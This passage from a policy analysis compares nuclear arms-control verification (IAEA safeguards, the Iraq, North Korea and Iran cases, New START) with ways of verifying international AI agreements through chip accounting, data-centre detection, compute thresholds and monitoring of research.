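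Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives two reasons why inspectors concentrate on fissile material. Getting it is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. It is also rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track.

Since the same plant can serve a reactor or a bomb, inspectors can't just look for forbidden equipment, and they keep accounts instead.

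The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this work, which it calls safeguards. Under its standard agreement, a state lists nearly every site that holds nuclear material and reports how much is there. Inspectors check these reports by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They also compare each building with its declared floor plan. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists tricks inspectors have to expect, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another site for an inspection.

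Baker points out that even false declarations are useful, because a dishonest state has to tell detailed lies that can contradict one another. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA thinks the building was very likely a secret reactor.

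### How quantity and time set the inspection schedule

Inspectors need to notice in time if a state diverts enough material for a bomb, and the IAEA has set figures for both the amount and the time. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for manufacturing losses. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else. The timeliness goal is the target time for detecting a diversion.

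The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA glossary. The timeliness goals appear in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a critical review by an American physicist.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
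| The same, in unused chemical compounds or fuel | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Under the timeliness goals, inspectors should check a store of separated plutonium about once a month. Once a year is enough for low-enriched uranium, because a state would have to enrich it further before it could make a bomb.

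The significant quantity determines how much inspectors have to measure on each visit. Suppose a store has 200 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state could steal 8 kilograms by emptying four cans or by taking 100 grams from each of 80. A quick weighing will reveal an empty can, but inspectors would have to weigh 87 cans chosen at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. Detecting 100 missing grams takes a much more precise instrument, but measuring just five cans would give a slightly better chance of finding at least one of the 80. Inspectors therefore make rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a few. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

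Critics dispute the IAEA's figures. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's amount. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Cochran would cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. He also finds it puzzling that the IAEA allows a month for detection when it thinks a state could turn the material into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. That estimate is realistic, since he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

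Cochran argues that even a month would be too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff must report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. Inspection of separated material therefore works mainly by deterrence. A treaty meant to give other states time to react has to stop the material from piling up in a usable form.

Accounting also works better for some forms of material than others. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, whose measurements are always slightly off. Cochran puts the discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passes through the plant. At a large commercial plant separating 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 40 to 80 kilograms, or five to ten significant quantities.

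The system is nevertheless cheap for what it covers. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Baker puts its 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

The first attempt at nuclear control was far more ambitious than safeguards. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. His plan drew on a State Department report that questioned whether inspectors alone could police rival national programmes. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment.

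The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto or let foreigners control its industry, and it was secretly building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. Better inspection would probably not have saved the plan, because the United States had a monopoly on the bomb and the Soviet Union was determined to end it.

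By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals. Daley interprets their dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year as a disagreement about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The partial test ban they signed needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect radioactive debris from tests in the air. Both superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

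Detection has since improved enough to largely remove the technical obstacle of 1963, but the political one remains. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later the countries ratified treaties capping the size of underground explosions. A global network of about 300 stations now monitors for tests, and it detected all six that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. The complete ban that the network was built to verify opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. It still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023.

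### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Until 1991 inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, passed these inspections while running a secret weapons programme. At Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, inspectors visited the declared buildings while Iraqi scientists worked on the programme in others nearby. Elsewhere Iraq was building plants to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. After the Gulf War, UN resolutions gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over inspectors' heads as they photographed lorries carrying the magnets away.

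After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, hoping to finish before the next inspection revealed it. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

The IAEA began reforming its safeguards in 1993 and adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere else in the country. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, and laboratories examine the dust for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can reveal how highly enriched the uranium is. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the most significant changes to safeguards came after 1991 and altered the philosophy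 of verification as well as the inspectors' daily work.

Checking declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones, as the chemical inspectors found in Syria, and the IAEA has no equally thorough way to search the rest of a country. Baker concludes that most leads come from national intelligence agencies, which can choose whether to share them. A government that accuses a rival on secret evidence may not persuade anyone, so at this stage the IAEA contributes mainly by confirming the tip in a way other countries will believe.

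Centrifuges have made uranium enrichment plants easier to hide. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year would use less than 100 kilowatts of power and cover about 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court. The older type of plant, which pumped uranium gas through barriers, needed far more space and electricity.

The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect the difference between the two tasks. In 2024, 137 states had the Additional Protocol in force alongside a standard agreement. According to an IAEA release carried in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), the Agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material.

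### North Korea, where inspectors found the discrepancy

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had not declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to both. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

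A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production under IAEA monitoring for eight years. The deal collapsed after Washington accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The accounting had worked, but other governments could not agree on a response that would stop a state willing to leave the treaty.

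This affects how far to trust Baker's favourable summary of the nuclear cases. Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear agreement has no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems repeatedly missed undeclared sites, though the programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. North Korea never applied the Additional Protocol, so its bomb does not contradict the claim. But Baker counts detections, and a state that is caught may still get the weapon. There are also few known attempts to cheat, and undiscovered attempts would not appear in the count.

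South Africa, by contrast, built six bombs, dismantled them as its security improved, and joined the NPT in 1991. Its government wanted the inspections to succeed, and inspectors still had to work through years of production data to check that it had declared all its material.

### Iran since June 2025

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006. It did so again from January 2016, under a deal that limited its enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. While the protocol applied, inspectors used it to visit three undeclared places. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told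 its board in 2025 that they had found man-made uranium particles at each.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on the 13th, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined in on the 22nd, and the inspectors left the country.

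Iran then held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month.

They have not seen it since. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, signed an agreement with the IAEA on new procedures in September, and let inspectors into some undamaged sites that autumn. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and again hit nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Washington and Tehran signed an interim accord in June. Grossi said it required inspections, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said days earlier there were no plans to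 admit inspectors (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

As of November, the IAEA had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

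Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption would confuse cause and effect. Najafi has an interest in saying so, but a country that expects more air strikes does have reason to fear that inspectors' findings will be used to choose targets.

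The strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. They also left inspectors without a current account of where the uranium was. Inspectors need a new declaration from Iran and a chance to measure the material again, because they can't restore that account from the old figures.

### How Washington and Moscow counted missiles

The superpowers check each other's compliance with their agreements, without the IAEA. They mostly count missiles and bombers, which are larger and easier to see than fissile material.

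SALT I had no inspectors, but the INF Treaty of 1987, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010 included inspections. Each side declared how many missiles and bombers it had at each base, and some treaties used serial numbers to identify individual missiles. Inspectors then visited a limited number of bases each year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty, and used simple methods such as counting and measuring with tape. Because the declarations were broken down by base, finding the wrong number at a single base was enough to show that a report was false.

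Inspectors visited only declared sites, and each government searched for hidden missiles with its own satellites and spies. The treaties banned jamming the satellites or covering mobile missiles with nets. Under the INF Treaty and START I, teams of about 30 monitors also lived beside certain missile factories and checked what came out. New START dropped these teams, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

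New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

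Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and by August the two were not talking, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, a shared aim that sets no limits (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

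A separate 1988 agreement on giving notice of missile launches did not depend on New START, and each country can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are on a missile, and inspectors no longer count them. Either country could now add warheads to its existing missiles, and the other would have to guess how many.

### Scores for three nuclear limits

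| Limit | Value of what a state gives up | Detectability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first weapon (NPT) | Medium for a state with a nuclear ally, high for an isolated one | High at declared sites, low to medium elsewhere | Nearly all comply; the exceptions are mostly states without a dependable protector |
| A cap on deployed weapons (New START) | Low to medium | High with inspectors, medium by satellite alone | Both largely complied while inspections lasted |
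| Abolition (the 2017 treaty) | High | Low for a few hidden warheads | No nuclear power has joined |

The pattern fits the map, and even valuable weapons can be controlled when the limit leaves states most of what they value. The scores are weak evidence because they were given after the event. The cap is the row most open to dispute, because Washington and Moscow both had more weapons than they thought they needed by the 1990s, and some of the reductions might have happened without a treaty.

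### Three readings of the nuclear cases for AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic, arguing that with the right preparation, checking compliance with rules on large AI training runs would be no harder than tasks that states have already managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing their users' data, and an early, limited inspection system whose powers can grow. Each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced a weaker one. Safeguards started with research reactors and spread to all nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Governments may hesitate to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers told each other where they based their missiles.

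Baker's argument holds only if training uses thousands of specialised chips and ordinary chips cannot do the same work. Since 2023, the shift towards post-training has made the first condition harder to meet. Baker adds that states give AI security a lower priority than nuclear security, so they will accept a smaller burden.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA works inside a country to check that a civilian programme stays civilian, while arms control inspectors check whether a rival is keeping a bargain. A US–Chinese cap on AI would need an agreed protocol between rivals, and rules for civilian data centres would need something more like the IAEA. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. They still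 advise doing the technical work before a political opening appears. The test ban supports both points, since the sensors were ready before governments were ready to agree.

Daley is more doubtful that the parties would want a deal. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A government that expects a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has no similar reason to hold back, and Baruch's failure in 1946 is a fair precedent for that worry. Daley also argues the problems of verification make one another worse. Better analysis catches more cheating but also reveals more secrets from the same inspection. If the parties respond by restricting access, doubts remain, and domestic opponents can use those doubts to demand even more intrusive checks. He therefore thinks warning each other of large training runs is more achievable than capping capabilities.

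Baker and Daley are largely compatible, because Baker mainly asks whether states could check compliance, while Daley assumes that states share an interest in checking it and asks what could still go wrong.

A more basic objection to all three is that chips have broader civilian uses than nuclear material. Nuclear power is a substantial industry, but it uses its material at a small number of guarded sites, and most companies never meet an IAEA inspector. Businesses, scientists and public services all use advanced chips, so a similar system would affect far more owners and commercial secrets. Inspectors could partly answer this objection by counting only the most advanced chips in very large clusters, but this would help only as long as dangerous work requires such clusters.

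A harder problem is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same AI capability with less compute, and Baker accepts that a threshold would have to change to keep up. A bomb, by contrast, will need kilograms of plutonium in 2050, as it did in 1945, although experts still disagree about how many. Chips also leave no radioactive dust that inspectors could swab from a room's walls to learn what someone had trained there.

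### What carries over to any scarce physical input

Material accounting carries over best to AI. It depends on an input that violators need, that few suppliers make, and that inspectors can count. Like fuel rods and unlike powder, chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. The owner declares how many are at each site, and inspectors check a random sample.

Other treaties can also reuse the method behind the IAEA's inspection schedule. Negotiators decide how much of the input would matter, estimate how long a violator would need to turn it into the forbidden capability, and schedule inspections accordingly. If the conversion would take less time than other states need to respond, more frequent inspections will not be enough, and the treaty has to limit how much of the input anyone can hold in a form that can be converted quickly.

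An accounting system can't find what a state leaves out of its declaration. A treaty on any scarce input would therefore need intelligence agencies willing to share what they know and inspectors with the right to visit undeclared places. The IAEA gained broad inspection powers of this kind only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb, and they still bind only the states that agree to them. If negotiators can get only a weak inspection system at first, they should write its rules so that members can extend its powers quickly after a scandal.

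## What outsiders can see of AI development

Cyber offence, biological uplift and autonomous replication all depend on the same process of building a model, so a scorer can grade the signs of that process once for all three. The grades in this section are for late 2026 and will soon be out of date.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the verification of any agreement on compute into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. They compared eight published proposals and found that most of the detailed measures deal with monitored chips. They argue that the search for undeclared chips will fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

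### Chips

Only a few firms supply the machines and parts for advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Inspectors at a handful of plants could count nearly every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could build a secret plant for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. China is developing its own industry, but Epoch AI, a research institute, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

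Tracing the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Epoch AI estimates the stock from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Using its data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have an identified corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

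The bound is approximate. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated both the "Other" owners' total and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the unexplained remainder. Smuggling also adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

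Outsiders can also compare two countries' trade records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. A gap like this can show that shipments are missing from one country's records, but not where the servers are.

Outsiders cannot tell from ownership alone where AI chips are or what they are used for. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but much of it is rented out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so Epoch AI lists those chips under the cloud companies. In September 2026 it began publishing separate estimates of chip use for five leading developers, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its catalogue of individual data centres covers only large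 sites and accounts for about 15 per cent of the world's chips.

### Data centres

Chips turn electricity into heat that the owner has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts (MW) and would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling at that scale usually takes large chillers and rows of cooling towers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 has nothing distinctive on the outside.

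Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

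Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that even these may look too ordinary to find without a lead. It recommends satellite images mainly for following construction at known sites. In October 2024, Khazna announced that its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, would be running by the third quarter of 2025. Images from August 2025 still showed bare foundations under part of the main building.

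Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025, when the company had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI removed the extra turbines. Analysts also used the site's cooling equipment to estimate its power at 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW.

Outsiders can make similar estimates for less open countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and information about the chips available to put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has fewer than 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, about half the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, so a site with Huawei's chips would reach 10 MW with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.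 A site with more efficient chips could hold more H100-equivalents before reaching 10 MW, so the scorer should recalculate the limit in chips whenever a new generation comes out.

Electricity records can also point to a data centre, which draws power steadily day and night. But an analyst needs the utility's cooperation to see the records, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

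All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state did try, outsiders could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain.

### The cost of false alarms

Analysts also have to clear the innocent sites that their methods flag. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. Suppose that one data centre is carrying out a forbidden training run, and that a method flags 90 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of innocent sites (both percentages are invented).

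| Sites searched | Number of data centres | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 17–66 | About 1–5% |
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 500–1,500 | About 0.06–0.2% |

The chemical weapons inspectors carried out about 240 industry inspections a year. At that rate, a similar body could visit every flagged site above 10 MW within about three months. Visiting the flagged sites above 0.1 MW would take two to six years, and a violator would probably have finished by then.

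Analysts can shorten the list by acting only when two methods flag the same site. If the methods are independent and equally good, they both flag a compliant site 0.25 per cent of the time, which leaves 25 to 75 false alarms among sites above 0.1 MW. The chance of flagging the violator falls from 90 to 81 per cent. Real methods would do worse at this size because the physical differences they depend on have mostly disappeared.

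The count is probably too low. It is three years old and likely missed many company-owned and Chinese data centres. It also leaves out other buildings with the same power use, of which the United States alone has millions. If states declare their data centres and inspectors monitor them, analysts can concentrate on the remaining sites.

### How a falling requirement moves a capability out of sight

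The size of a site limits how much training its owner can do in a given time. If training uses 35 per cent of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is an assumption, 10,000 chips perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 33 days. The table shows what it takes to finish other runs in the same time.

| Training run | H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visibility if nobody hides the site |
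|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | Good |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | Near the limit for satellites |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none |

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer at the frontier is still easy to notice. A 10²⁵ FLOP run on 1,000 chips would take about 330 days, giving outsiders ten times as long to learn of it as the same run on 10,000 chips.

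The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million to train a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is right, 1,000 of the same chips could have trained V3 in about 116 days.

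Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and gets factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. The next table starts with a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today.

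| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 1,000 chips can do it in 33 days | Time until 100 chips can |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Under a treaty, a capability could therefore become undetectable within a year or stay detectable for several. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect the longer period. It attributes 88 per cent of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may thus have come from growing compute, in which case a cap on compute would slow it. However, the evidence is partly extrapolated and covers only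 pre-training, while many recent gains have come from post-training and reasoning.

Treaty drafters have to choose a threshold despite this uncertainty. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 33 days would take a million H100-equivalents, which would be hard to overlook. But developers might be able to build dangerous models with far less compute. A limit of 10²⁴ would catch more of these models, but it would also cover runs that satellites can't find. The proposal with that limit would therefore monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. It would start monitoring training at 10²² FLOP, which a cluster of that size would take about three weeks to perform.

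Barnett proposes lowering the threshold over time and restricting the research that makes it obsolete. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted an agreement to halt frontier development. Barnett also thinks nobody can say in advance when the threshold will be too high to work, because researchers cannot predict what a model can do from the compute that went into it.

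### What inspectors could learn at a known data centre

Inspectors can find a data centre without learning what it is computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Engineers would install monitoring hardware in the data centres. The two sides of an agreement would also build and check a shared data centre, where software could analyse confidential records without revealing them to either side.

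The Oxford-led report, from July 2025, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from the same month, examines a narrower case, the use of thousands of chips for several months. It describes six layers of checking:

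- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence work by national agencies

States could set up the three human layers fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff. The three technical layers need research first, and until that is done, a determined state could probably evade them.

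Both reports are more hopeful than Koopmanschap and Barten, mostly because they concentrate on a different task, verifying what a government's known chips have done. A government that lets inspectors in can prove this, but it has a much harder time proving that it has no other chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists showing that there are no hidden data centres as a separate goal, for which satellite images only supplement its six layers.

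Timing could also weaken the hopeful case. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold over the five years that Harack and colleagues allow, so a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41. The new equipment would work well in declared data centres, but a violator would need only a few racks elsewhere.

### Research on better algorithms

Research into reducing the compute needed for training leaves even fewer physical signs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute each one took from the original papers. About half needed less capacity than eight H100s. The first models to use the transformer, the design behind most current language models, were trained on machines with eight older chips. Nine of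 the 36 used almost no total compute because they do the same calculation more efficiently, although some took many chips to test.

The numbers come only from published experiments on open models, so they leave out failed attempts and most later large-scale tests. But researchers short of chips would probably find ways to use fewer. The median amount of hardware used to develop an innovation roughly doubled each year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. If so, new research would become easier to notice while the training it improves becomes harder to notice.

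*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. Scher, who works at MIRI, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. But small clusters are of limited use to researchers. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a team has to test them at scale before relying on them.

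| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants | Someone has to talk or leave a clue |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Covers only groups that declare themselves |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, filters on what models are asked to do | Misses undeclared chips |
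| Spread of know-how and models | 3 | Security for algorithms and for models that can do AI research | Prevents violations but does not detect them |

Scher puts most trust in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and a treaty could copy the scheme. Automated code review would reveal fewer of a declared organisation's secrets than human inspectors would. Inspectors could also check the code of every large training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would risk discovery if it used the algorithm on a large monitored cluster.

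Researchers may be easier to watch than their computers. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and a government that recruited the best of them into a secret programme might have trouble explaining their disappearance. But watching researchers may not reveal such a programme, since the Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme until a director defected.

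The number of people will also matter less as AI systems take over research work, which companies are already trying to automate. A project that uses copies of a model in place of researchers has fewer people who might defect or whose absence from a university department might be noticed. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, since a project with capable enough models would need only chips.

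### Weights and open release

The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte (Barnett 2026), which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A finished frontier model can run on a cluster of only a few chips. An agreement to stop the use of a finished model therefore requires monitoring far smaller sites than an agreement to stop its training.

Deletion is not a reliable remedy. Developers normally save many copies of a model during training, across many chips, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has destroyed every copy. A state could delete a forbidden model and still fail to convince its rivals that it had. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, since they will struggle to control such models later.

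When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can see the release and test what the model can do. Publication also ends control over the model's development, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. MIRI's draft agreement would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP on some models, an amount of computation that 100 chips can do in 33 days. Outsiders would have almost no chance of noticing a violation by satellite.

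If a model is shared privately with a small group, authorities might still be able to stop the file from spreading, but they could not confirm that nobody had already copied it. The detectability score for an open-weight model should therefore change when the model is released. Until then, it should reflect how visible the original training run is. After release, it should reflect only what the next user has to do, which is often much less than training the model took.

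### What the law makes developers disclose

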